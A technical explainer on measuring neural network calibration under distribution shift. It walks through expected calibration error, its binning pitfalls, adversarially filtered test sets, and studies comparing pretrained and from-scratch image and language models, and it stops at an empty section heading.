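# Whether Pretraining and Scale Keep Model Confidence Calibrated Under Distribution Shift

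## What calibration is and why changed data threaten it

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often the model is right. A weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of them. The same test applies to neural networks that label photographs, screen tissue slides for tumours or answer questions, and it matters most where people act on the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a medical diagnosis network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, it will not pass the case on.

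Developers usually check calibration on data from the same source as the training data. Once a model is in use, the data change, for example because a hospital buys a different scanner, the season changes, or users ask new kinds of questions. The model's confidence then tends to match its accuracy less closely. Studies since 2020 suggest that this effect is smaller in models with broad pretraining, and smaller in large models than in small ones, but how far that holds is unsettled.

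### Measuring the gap

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Models that write free text need other measures of confidence. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and uses two such measures. The first is a percentage that the model states along with its answer. The second is how often the model gives each answer when asked the same question 100 times.

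Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Confidence above accuracy is overconfidence, and confidence below accuracy is underconfidence.

No finite test set allows a check at every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

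$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. For each bin, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the average confidence.

Take a classifier that sorts 20 photographs into ten animal species, and use three bins of equal width:

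| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.155, or 15.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. In the bottom bin, the model is underconfident. Over all 20 photographs, the average confidence is 0.675 and the accuracy is 0.60, a difference of only 0.075, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. ECE avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute gap in each bin.

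A low ECE does not make a model useful. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Its ECE is zero, but it cannot distinguish the cats from the other pictures. Reports of calibration should therefore include accuracy as well.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and temperature scaling

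Training a network means adjusting its weights, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only examples of the task. Pretraining first trains the network on a large general dataset, such as text from books and websites or hundreds of millions of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights on the particular task, which may have only a few thousand examples. For large language models, pretraining on text produces a base model, which only predicts the next word or word fragment. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model.

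Temperature scaling corrects a trained model's confidence without changing its weights. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2, the same logits give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The labels stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on held-out examples.

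### What counts as a shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Researchers call test data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and test data from elsewhere out-of-distribution. The calibration experiments use several quite different kinds of shift.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged version of the validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Experimenters can therefore increase the shift while keeping the objects in the pictures the same.

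In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set with 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, labelled by paid workers who were given the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. If accuracy falls this much on such a careful copy, hardly any new test set is free of shift.

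Test data may come from a different source or genre than the training data. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned models on one text collection and tested them on a related one. For example, they trained models to spot paraphrases among questions from the website Quora, then tested them on tweets. They trained other models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on the same task in unfamiliar genres.

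*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. In a second, it learns to identify animal species in pictures from some automatic wildlife cameras and is tested on pictures from others. The collection also covers a milder case, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Later calibration work has used these datasets, including *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), which lists angle, lighting, background and vegetation among the differences between cameras.

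**Unfamiliar questions.** Outsiders rarely know what text a large language model was trained on, so they cannot tell exactly what falls outside it. Researchers instead use obscure or very hard questions, such as those in SimpleQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields. This is shift in a looser sense, because a hard question may still closely resemble the training text.

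A model that handles one kind of shift well may fail under another. Koh and colleagues cite image models that are robust to corrupted images but not to a change of dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### How the question arose

In 2005, according to Guo and colleagues, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were poorly calibrated. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, got 44.9% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. A modern 110-layer ResNet got only 27.8% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%. To isolate the effect of size, they varied the depth and width of ResNets separately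 on the same data. ECE rose substantially as the networks grew, even where classification error fell.

They proposed an explanation but did not claim to have proved it. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence, and a bigger network can raise it more. On new images the extra confidence is unwarranted. Late in one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on test images rose, so the network was becoming more accurate as its probabilities got worse. Besides size, they linked worse calibration to batch normalization (a common training aid) and to weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

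The effect is strongest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, LeNet had an ECE of 3.0% and the 110-layer ResNet 4.6%. A 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images against CIFAR's 45,000, had an ECE of 5.5%. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the figures fit the idea that size harms calibration when a network is large for the amount of data it learns from. Two of the networks in the study were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, one to recognise bird species and the other car models. Their ECEs were 9.2% and 4.3%. The study did not include the same networks trained from scratch for comparison.

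Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues stated that the method requires choosing the temperature on data from the same distribution as the test data.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, examined what happens when that condition fails. They trained networks on images, text and advertising records, applied a range of methods for improving confidence estimates, and tested them on increasingly shifted data, including images with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates both got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the uncorrected network had a median ECE of 12.7%, and ECE was 28.8% or more in the worst quarter of the test sets. Temperature scaling cut the median by more than half, to 4.9%, but cut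 the threshold for the worst quarter by only a little more than a third, to 18.0%. On the advertising data, where shift was simulated by randomly replacing entries in the records, temperature scaling raised median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

Larger networks, with twice as many filters per layer, were also no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best overall, but it only slowed the decline in accuracy and calibration. Results were worst when no available label was correct. Most methods confidently assigned digit labels to images that were not digits.

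Ovadia and colleagues did not test what broad pretraining would add. Later studies of pretrained models seemed to show the opposite pattern. Desai and Durrett reported that pretrained language models had calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower on shifted text than older networks without such pretraining. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that in most model families (sets of models with the same architecture and training recipe but different sizes), the larger models were better calibrated under shift.

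### Three claims in one

"Large pretrained models stay calibrated" combines three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. *Pretraining helps.* Given the same architecture, task and shifted test set, a network that starts from pretrained weights has a lower calibration error than one that starts from random weights.
2. *Size helps.* Within one model family, larger members have a lower calibration error on shifted data than smaller members.
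3. *The help survives chat training.* Whatever calibration a base language model gains from pretraining and size is still there after post-training.

The claim about pretraining is plausible. Wang's (2023) survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, traces much overconfidence to large networks that overfit scarce data, and suggests that pretraining can ease the scarcity. But a fair test would vary only pretraining, and in the early comparisons size and architecture differed too. Desai and Durrett's pretrained models had 110 million parameters, while the larger of the models without pretraining had 4 million and a different architecture. Minderer and colleagues, who could separate some of these factors, concluded that neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between image model families, and suspected that architecture played a part.

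"Helps" can also mean two things. A model may have a lower calibration error on shifted data because that error grows less under the shift or because it was lower to begin with. Only the first shows that something protects calibration when data change, and we can't distinguish the two from ECE on shifted data alone.

Chat training raises a separate difficulty because it changes the model after pretraining. The calibration record of chat models is mixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the calibration error of most models on Humanity's Last Exam above 70%, although that benchmark squares the gaps before averaging them, so the figure is not an ECE. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models from several families consistently attached high confidence to wrong answers when the researchers used SimpleQA's request for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares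 fifteen models, reports better results for some of them. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Two models and a human tester scored between 0.102 and 0.105, while five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. Scores for finished chat models cannot settle the third claim by themselves, since it concerns the difference between a chat model and the base model it came from.

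## How a shift turns into calibration error, and how the measurement can mislead

Under distribution shift a model usually gets more answers wrong. That alone does not harm its calibration, which suffers only if confidence fails to fall by the same amount. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and the bins add up to a simple total:

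$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If the model is overconfident in every bin both before and after the shift, it follows that

$$\text{rise in ECE} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence}.$$

The equation fails when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. ECE is then larger than the overall difference, as it was for the 20 animal photographs.

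### Three ways to look robust

Suppose a shift lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 80% to 60% and its mean confidence from 84% to 74%. Accuracy falls by 20 points and confidence by 10, so ECE rises by 10 points. Three other classifiers could have a lower ECE on the same shifted data, each for a different reason. The numbers are invented, and each classifier is either overconfident in all its bins or underconfident in all of them, so its ECE equals the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy.

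| Classifier | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% → 60% | 84% → 74% | 4% → 14% |
| Accuracy falls less | 80% → 72% | 84% → 80% | 4% → 8% |
| Confidence follows accuracy | 80% → 60% | 84% → 65% | 4% → 5% |
| Underconfident at the start | 80% → 60% | 72% → 62% | 8% → 2% |

When accuracy falls less, confidence still drops only half as far as accuracy, just as in the ordinary classifier, but the resulting gap is smaller because the accuracy drop is smaller. When confidence follows accuracy, the classifier makes as many new mistakes as the ordinary one, but its confidence falls to match. This second case best fits the phrase "stays calibrated".

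The underconfident classifier has the lowest ECE on the shifted data, but its accuracy and confidence fall by the same amounts as the ordinary classifier's. Its confidence started 8 points below its accuracy and ended 2 points above. A stronger shift that lowered accuracy by another 10 points and confidence by another 5 would raise its ECE to 7%. Minderer and colleagues saw this pattern in one family of image models. The models' ECE improved on corrupted images, but no longer did once temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs had removed the initial underconfidence.

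A model's fall in accuracy should also be compared with the fall expected from its original accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that accuracy on ordinary photographs largely predicts accuracy on new ones. They therefore call a model robust only if it is more accurate than this trend predicts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, and not always by much. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, one network trained on an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the predicted 8.6. With confidence unchanged, that difference would lower ECE by about one point. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, some models gained far more from extra data, up to 29 points. The share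 of a pretrained model's ECE advantage that comes from accuracy may therefore vary a lot between shifts.

### The direction of the error

ECE is the same for a model that is 5 points overconfident and one that is 5 points underconfident. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, recover the direction by dropping the absolute value:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

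The bins cancel out of this sum, so signed ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence. It is positive when underconfidence predominates and negative when overconfidence does. For the underconfident classifier in the table, it goes from +8% to −2%, which shows the change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

The cancellation is also a weakness, because a model that is overconfident on half its answers and equally underconfident on the other half has a signed ECE of zero. Seligmann and colleagues therefore report both signed ECE and ECE, which were usually close in size in their experiments. For an ordinary network on pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, signed ECE was −4.57% and ECE was 4.63%. For another network, which judged whether online comments were toxic, the figures were −31.62% and 31.62% on the group of comments where its accuracy was lowest. When the sizes match this closely,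 the model errs in the same direction almost everywhere, so subtracting accuracy from confidence measures the calibration error correctly.

### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

Any classifier can reach an ECE of zero, as Pavlovic's cat model did, by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the classifier's accuracy. All the predictions then land in one bin, where ECE is the gap between that confidence and the accuracy, which is zero.

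A comparison of two models that check 200 tissue slides for tumours shows what such a model lacks. Both label 150 slides correctly. The uniform model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. The discriminating model gives 0.95 to 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 0.55 to the other 100, of which 55 are right. Both have an ECE of zero. But if a hospital sends the discriminating model's 100 low-confidence slides to a doctor, only 5 errors remain among the rest. The uniform model's confidence gives the hospital no basis for choosing slides, and sending 100 at random would leave about 25 errors among the rest.

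The Brier score tells these models apart. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer i and $a_i$ for its outcome (1 or 0), the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - a_i)^2.$$

(Another version adds up the squared differences over all the labels, not just the chosen one.) Among answers that share a confidence c and have accuracy α, the average works out as

$$(c - \alpha)^2 + \alpha(1 - \alpha).$$

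The left-hand term is a squared calibration gap. The right-hand term is small when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong, and largest when they are evenly mixed. The uniform model scores 0.1875 and the discriminating model 0.1475. The left-hand term is zero for both models, so the difference comes entirely from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

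Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Researchers usually flip the sign so that lower is better, as with the training penalty that Guo and colleagues examined. The uniform model scores 0.56 and the discriminating model 0.44. Log-likelihood penalizes extreme confidence in wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. The squared penalty for one answer cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 when a model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, and 9.2 when it gives 0.01%. A few confident errors on shifted data can therefore dominate the average.

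Neither score isolates calibration, because both also improve when a model becomes more accurate. To account for this, Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting each score from classification error, then compared how far each model lay above or below it. Their model families compared with one another much as they had under ECE. This agreement is reassuring because, unlike ECE, neither score requires bins.

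### How the number of bins changes the result

Binning distorts ECE in two opposite ways. A wide bin can mix overconfident and underconfident predictions, whose errors cancel before the formula takes the absolute gap, and this makes ECE too low. A bin with few predictions gives a noisy accuracy estimate, and because ECE counts a gap in either direction as error, the noise makes ECE too high.

The noise can be large. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 10 predictions with confidence 0.8. On average 8 will be right, but in any one sample it may be 7 or 10. The absolute gap between its confidence and its accuracy in the sample averages 9.7 percentage points. With confidence and true accuracy both at 0.5, the average gap is 12.3 points, and at 0.95 it is 6.0. All these models have a true calibration error of zero, but the more accurate ones appear better calibrated.

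Minderer and colleagues worked out this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be the confidence. In a bin of $n_i$ predictions, noise inflates the squared gap by an average of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(C) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, C)\bigr).$$

The variance of A is greatest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The covariance is larger when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which tends to reduce the inflation further for accurate models. Each bin's weight is proportional to its size, so the $n_i$ cancels. Every bin then adds its variance term divided by the total number of predictions, so the inflation grows with the number of bins.

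The number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse a finding. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a set of ResNets that differed in size and in the amount and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, the points lay close to a straight line, but it sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. Extra bins inflate ECE most for the less accurate models, so accuracy can appear to harm or help calibration in the same set of networks.

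Comparisons between familiar and shifted data have the same problem. A shift that takes accuracy from 80% towards 50% raises the noise even if true calibration is unchanged. Shifted test sets are also often smaller. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions for both 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 10,000 from the rebuilt test set, so each bin held 400 predictions for the first set and 100 for the second. In a perfectly calibrated bin at 80% accuracy, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points with 400 predictions and 3.2 with 100. Small rises in ECE under shift are therefore somewhat suspect unless the test sets are similar in size.

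No single number of bins is right for every test set. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that more bins show the relation between confidence and accuracy in finer detail, but only if each bin holds enough samples. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias of the ECE estimate and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier trained on the model's output probabilities. When calibration error is measured as the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, this classifier only has to identify whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low, not by how much. A simpler safeguard is to look at ECE and accuracy together. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the binning often changed how models ranked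 on ECE, but rarely changed which models no other model beat on both measures.

### Test sets built to defeat a model

Some shifted test sets are hard because their makers removed whatever an existing model got right. This filtering can create calibration error without any change to the model or the photographs. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model labels 10,000 photographs with 90% confidence and gets 9,000 right. If someone keeps only the 1,000 it got wrong, the model's confidence on them is still 90%, but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 90%.

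ImageNet-A, one of the shifted test sets Minderer and colleagues used, comes close to this. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on them. They kept only photographs that both versions mislabelled with at most 15% confidence in the correct class. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed, and 80 of those entered the test set after further selection. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, whereas classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes.

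The photographs in ImageNet-A expose weaknesses that many models share with ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much older network, scored 1.77%, and even a newer model with a quite different architecture reached only 28.2%. But accuracy improves differently on these photographs than on ordinary shifts. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, and later models recovered it slowly. A modestly better model can therefore have a much lower ECE on ImageNet-A simply because it no longer repeats ResNet-50's mistakes.

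HellaSwag is a similar case in text. A model reads a short description and picks the most likely of four continuations. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used one language model to write wrong endings and kept those that fooled another, BERT-Large. Human workers then helped remove wrong endings that seemed realistic. People answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and BERT-Large 47.3%. An earlier dataset, *SWAG* (2018), had filtered endings with much simpler models, and BERT reached 86% on it within about two months of publication. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG got only 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. That drop reflects both an ordinary shift, since HellaSwag adds how-to articles to SWAG's video captions, and the selection of endings that BERT gets wrong.

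The choice of filter also affects comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language test sets with each of 18 pretrained models in turn. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when its own pretrained version was the filter, and none rose. The stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the apparent overconfidence on those questions may come from doubtful labels. Humanity's Last Exam raises a related difficulty for chat models, because it excludes questions that leading models could answer.

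This bias can make pretraining look either less or more helpful than it is. HellaSwag's filter was a pretrained language model, which should put BERT and related models at a disadvantage. BERT-Large still scored highest among the models that Zellers and colleagues tested, so HellaSwag may understate its lead over networks trained from scratch. ImageNet-A's filter was trained only on ImageNet, and its selection favours stronger models, including those with broader pretraining.

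## Starting from pretrained weights instead of from scratch

Desai and Durrett compared two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with two older and much smaller networks, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM. DA has 382,000 parameters and matches words across a pair of sentences. ESIM also uses LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, which relate all the words in a text at once.

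### Four models on three pairs of datasets

Each model was trained for a task on one dataset, then tested on held-out examples from that dataset and on a related, shifted one. For inference, or judging whether one sentence follows from another, the training data came from SNLI and the shifted data from MNLI. For paraphrase detection, the training data were Quora questions and the shifted data were tweets from TwitterPPDB. For choosing the best continuation of a sentence, the training data came from SWAG and the shifted data from HellaSwag. The results are averages over five training runs, with ECE computed from 10 bins.

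| Training data → shifted data | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy + ECE on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 84.6 → 57.1 | 1.02 → 8.79 | 65.9 |
| | ESIM | 88.3 → 60.9 | 1.33 → 12.78 | 73.7 |
| | BERT | 90.0 → 73.5 | 2.54 → 7.03 | 80.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.93 → 3.62 | 82.4 |
| Quora → TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.9 → 83.4 | 3.37 → 9.79 | 93.2 |
| | ESIM | 87.8 → 84.0 | 3.65 → 8.38 | 92.4 |
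| | BERT | 90.3 → 87.6 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 96.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.33 → 9.55 | 96.3 |
| SWAG → HellaSwag | DA | 46.8 → 32.5 | 5.98 → 40.37 | 72.9 |
| | ESIM | 52.1 → 32.1 | 7.01 → 19.57 | 51.7 |
| | BERT | 79.4 → 34.5 | 2.49 → 12.62 | 47.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.76 → 11.93 | 53.6 |

The last column estimates mean confidence, which the paper does not report. The estimate is exact if a model is overconfident in every bin and too high otherwise. It is probably close for BERT and RoBERTa, because the temperatures that best fitted the shifted data were all above 1, which indicates overconfidence.

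The claim that calibration error can be "as much as 3.5× lower" with pretraining comes from MNLI, where ESIM had an ECE of 12.78% and RoBERTa 3.62%. Of the comparisons on shifted data, this is the most favourable to pretraining. DA, the simpler of the older networks, had an ECE on MNLI 2.4 times RoBERTa's and only 1.25 times BERT's.

The pretrained models' calibration advantage appeared only under the shift to MNLI. On SNLI, the familiar data, both older networks were better calibrated than BERT and RoBERTa. Part of the advantage on MNLI comes from a smaller loss of accuracy. ESIM lost 27.4 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 11.5 points, or 0.42 for each point lost. RoBERTa lost 12.4 points and its ECE rose by 1.7, or 0.14 for each point lost. At ESIM's rate, RoBERTa's ECE would have risen by 5.2 points. By this rough estimate, RoBERTa's smaller loss of accuracy explains about 6.3 of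 the 9.8 points between the two rises, and confidence that followed accuracy more closely explains the other 3.5.

The same calculation gives almost identical rates for BERT and DA, 0.27 and 0.28. BERT's ECE rose less than DA's because BERT made fewer new mistakes, and there is no sign that its confidence adapted better to them.

On TwitterPPDB, pretraining didn't help calibration. ESIM had the lowest ECE of the four models, 8.38%, which was slightly lower than BERT's and more than a percentage point lower than RoBERTa's. BERT and RoBERTa were still more accurate than ESIM, and they had been better calibrated on Quora. From Quora to TwitterPPDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% while its mean confidence rose from about 93% to 96%, and RoBERTa's figures are similar. The labels may be partly responsible. TwitterPPDB counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, which probably mislabels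 some pairs, and any model that is confident about those pairs will look overconfident.

The HellaSwag results are the best evidence in the table that accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference in calibration. BERT got 34.5% of the questions right and DA got 32.5%, both not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But BERT's mean confidence was about 47%, while DA's was about 73%. Compared with SWAG, BERT's confidence was 30 to 35 points lower, while DA's was about 20 points higher even though its accuracy was 14 points lower.

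This difference can't simply be credited to pretraining, because a change of design was enough to remove most of DA's overconfidence on HellaSwag, whatever its cause. ESIM also had no language-model pretraining and was no more accurate than DA on HellaSwag, but its ECE was less than half of DA's. The two older networks differ by 20.8 points in ECE, three times the difference between ESIM and BERT.

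The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of architecture and size, because Desai and Durrett did not include a BERT with random starting weights. The older networks also didn't start entirely from scratch. Both used GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, learned earlier from large amounts of text. The comparison is therefore between pretraining the whole network and pretraining only its word vectors.

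BERT and RoBERTa are a better-controlled comparison because they share an architecture and a size. RoBERTa's pretraining used more text and more training steps, and varied which words the model had to fill in. RoBERTa had lower ECE than BERT on all three familiar test sets. On the shifted sets, its ECE was about half of BERT's on MNLI, slightly lower on HellaSwag, and a percentage point higher on TwitterPPDB. More thorough pretraining therefore seems to improve calibration, though not on every dataset. Fine-tuning also affects calibration. Softening the labels used in fine-tuning reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSwag from 11.93% to 2.14% with the same pretrained weights.

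### The same network with and without pretraining

A cleaner test trains the same architecture twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) ran this test on images in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They were responding to He and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that pretraining only speeds up learning, because a network trained from scratch for long enough becomes just as accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for accuracy on ordinary images but suspected that it didn't hold for calibration.

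The experiment compared two copies of a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNet variant with more filters in each layer. One copy trained from scratch on the target dataset for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The other trained first on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, then on the target dataset for 10 or 20 epochs. The measure of calibration was ECE, with 100 predictions per bin.

| Dataset | ECE from scratch (%) | ECE with pretraining (%) |
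|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 7.0 | 2.9 |

The gain was largest on CIFAR-100, where Guo and colleagues had found the worst overconfidence. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so this fits the idea that pretraining makes up for scarce data. The gain doesn't seem to depend on having seen the target classes during pretraining. For the Tiny ImageNet test, Hendrycks and colleagues removed all 200 of its classes from the pretraining data, and ECE still fell by more than half. For CIFAR-10, pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes, worked nearly as well as pretraining on ImageNet.

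The two copies differed in more than their starting weights. The network without pretraining trained for 5 to 10 times as many epochs on the target data, and Guo and colleagues had seen probabilities get worse late in training even as accuracy improved. Some of the gain may therefore come from the shorter training. This matters for explaining the gain but less in practice, because pretraining makes the shorter training sufficient. The network without pretraining also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, while the pretrained network was fine-tuned without it.

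All these ECE figures are for familiar data. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest to testing calibration under shift when they showed the networks textures, scenes, random noise and other images that belonged to none of the known classes. They measured how often such an image received lower confidence than an ordinary test image, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Pretraining raised this rate from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100, from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10, and only from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. The pretrained networks were better at giving unfamiliar images lower confidence, but these figures measure only the order of the confidences, so a network could rank every unfamiliar image below every ordinary one and still be far too confident about both.

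The same kind of test gives less favourable results for text. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained transformer, with randomly initialised copies of the same models. The four tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the topic of news articles (AG-News) and the topic of Yahoo questions, and inference on MNLI, which here supplied the training data as well. Pretraining lowered ECE on SST-2 and AG-News but made almost no difference on Yahoo and MNLI.

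Chen and colleagues explain this by how well a model fits its training data. Pretraining improves the fit, which raises both accuracy and confidence. ECE falls if accuracy rises faster than confidence, but once accuracy has levelled off, a better fit only adds confidence and ECE rises. On their account, whether pretraining improves calibration depends on how much accuracy there is left to gain.

They also describe the two tasks that benefited as the simpler ones, but the size of the training sets may matter as much. SST-2 had 6,920 training examples and AG-News 10,000, while Yahoo had 126,000 and MNLI 373,067. Pretraining helped where task data were scarce, as it did most on CIFAR-100, but four datasets are too few to show whether simplicity or scarcity explains the benefit.

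The SST-2 test set has only 872 reviews, which Chen and colleagues divided into 100 bins of about nine each. With so few predictions per bin, noise inflates ECE more for the less accurate model, so a pretrained model could appear several points better calibrated just because it is more accurate. Noise is a smaller problem for AG-News, which has 7,600 test articles.

Their other main finding is that pretraining raised the average confidence of wrong answers on every task. They take this as a sign that the models do not learn what they don't know, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If its accuracy improves from 80% to 95%, the confidence of its wrong answers also rises from 80% to 95%, and it is still perfectly calibrated. The finding does show that a user can't expect a pretrained model's remaining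 errors to stand out by their low confidence.

### Natural shifts in image classification

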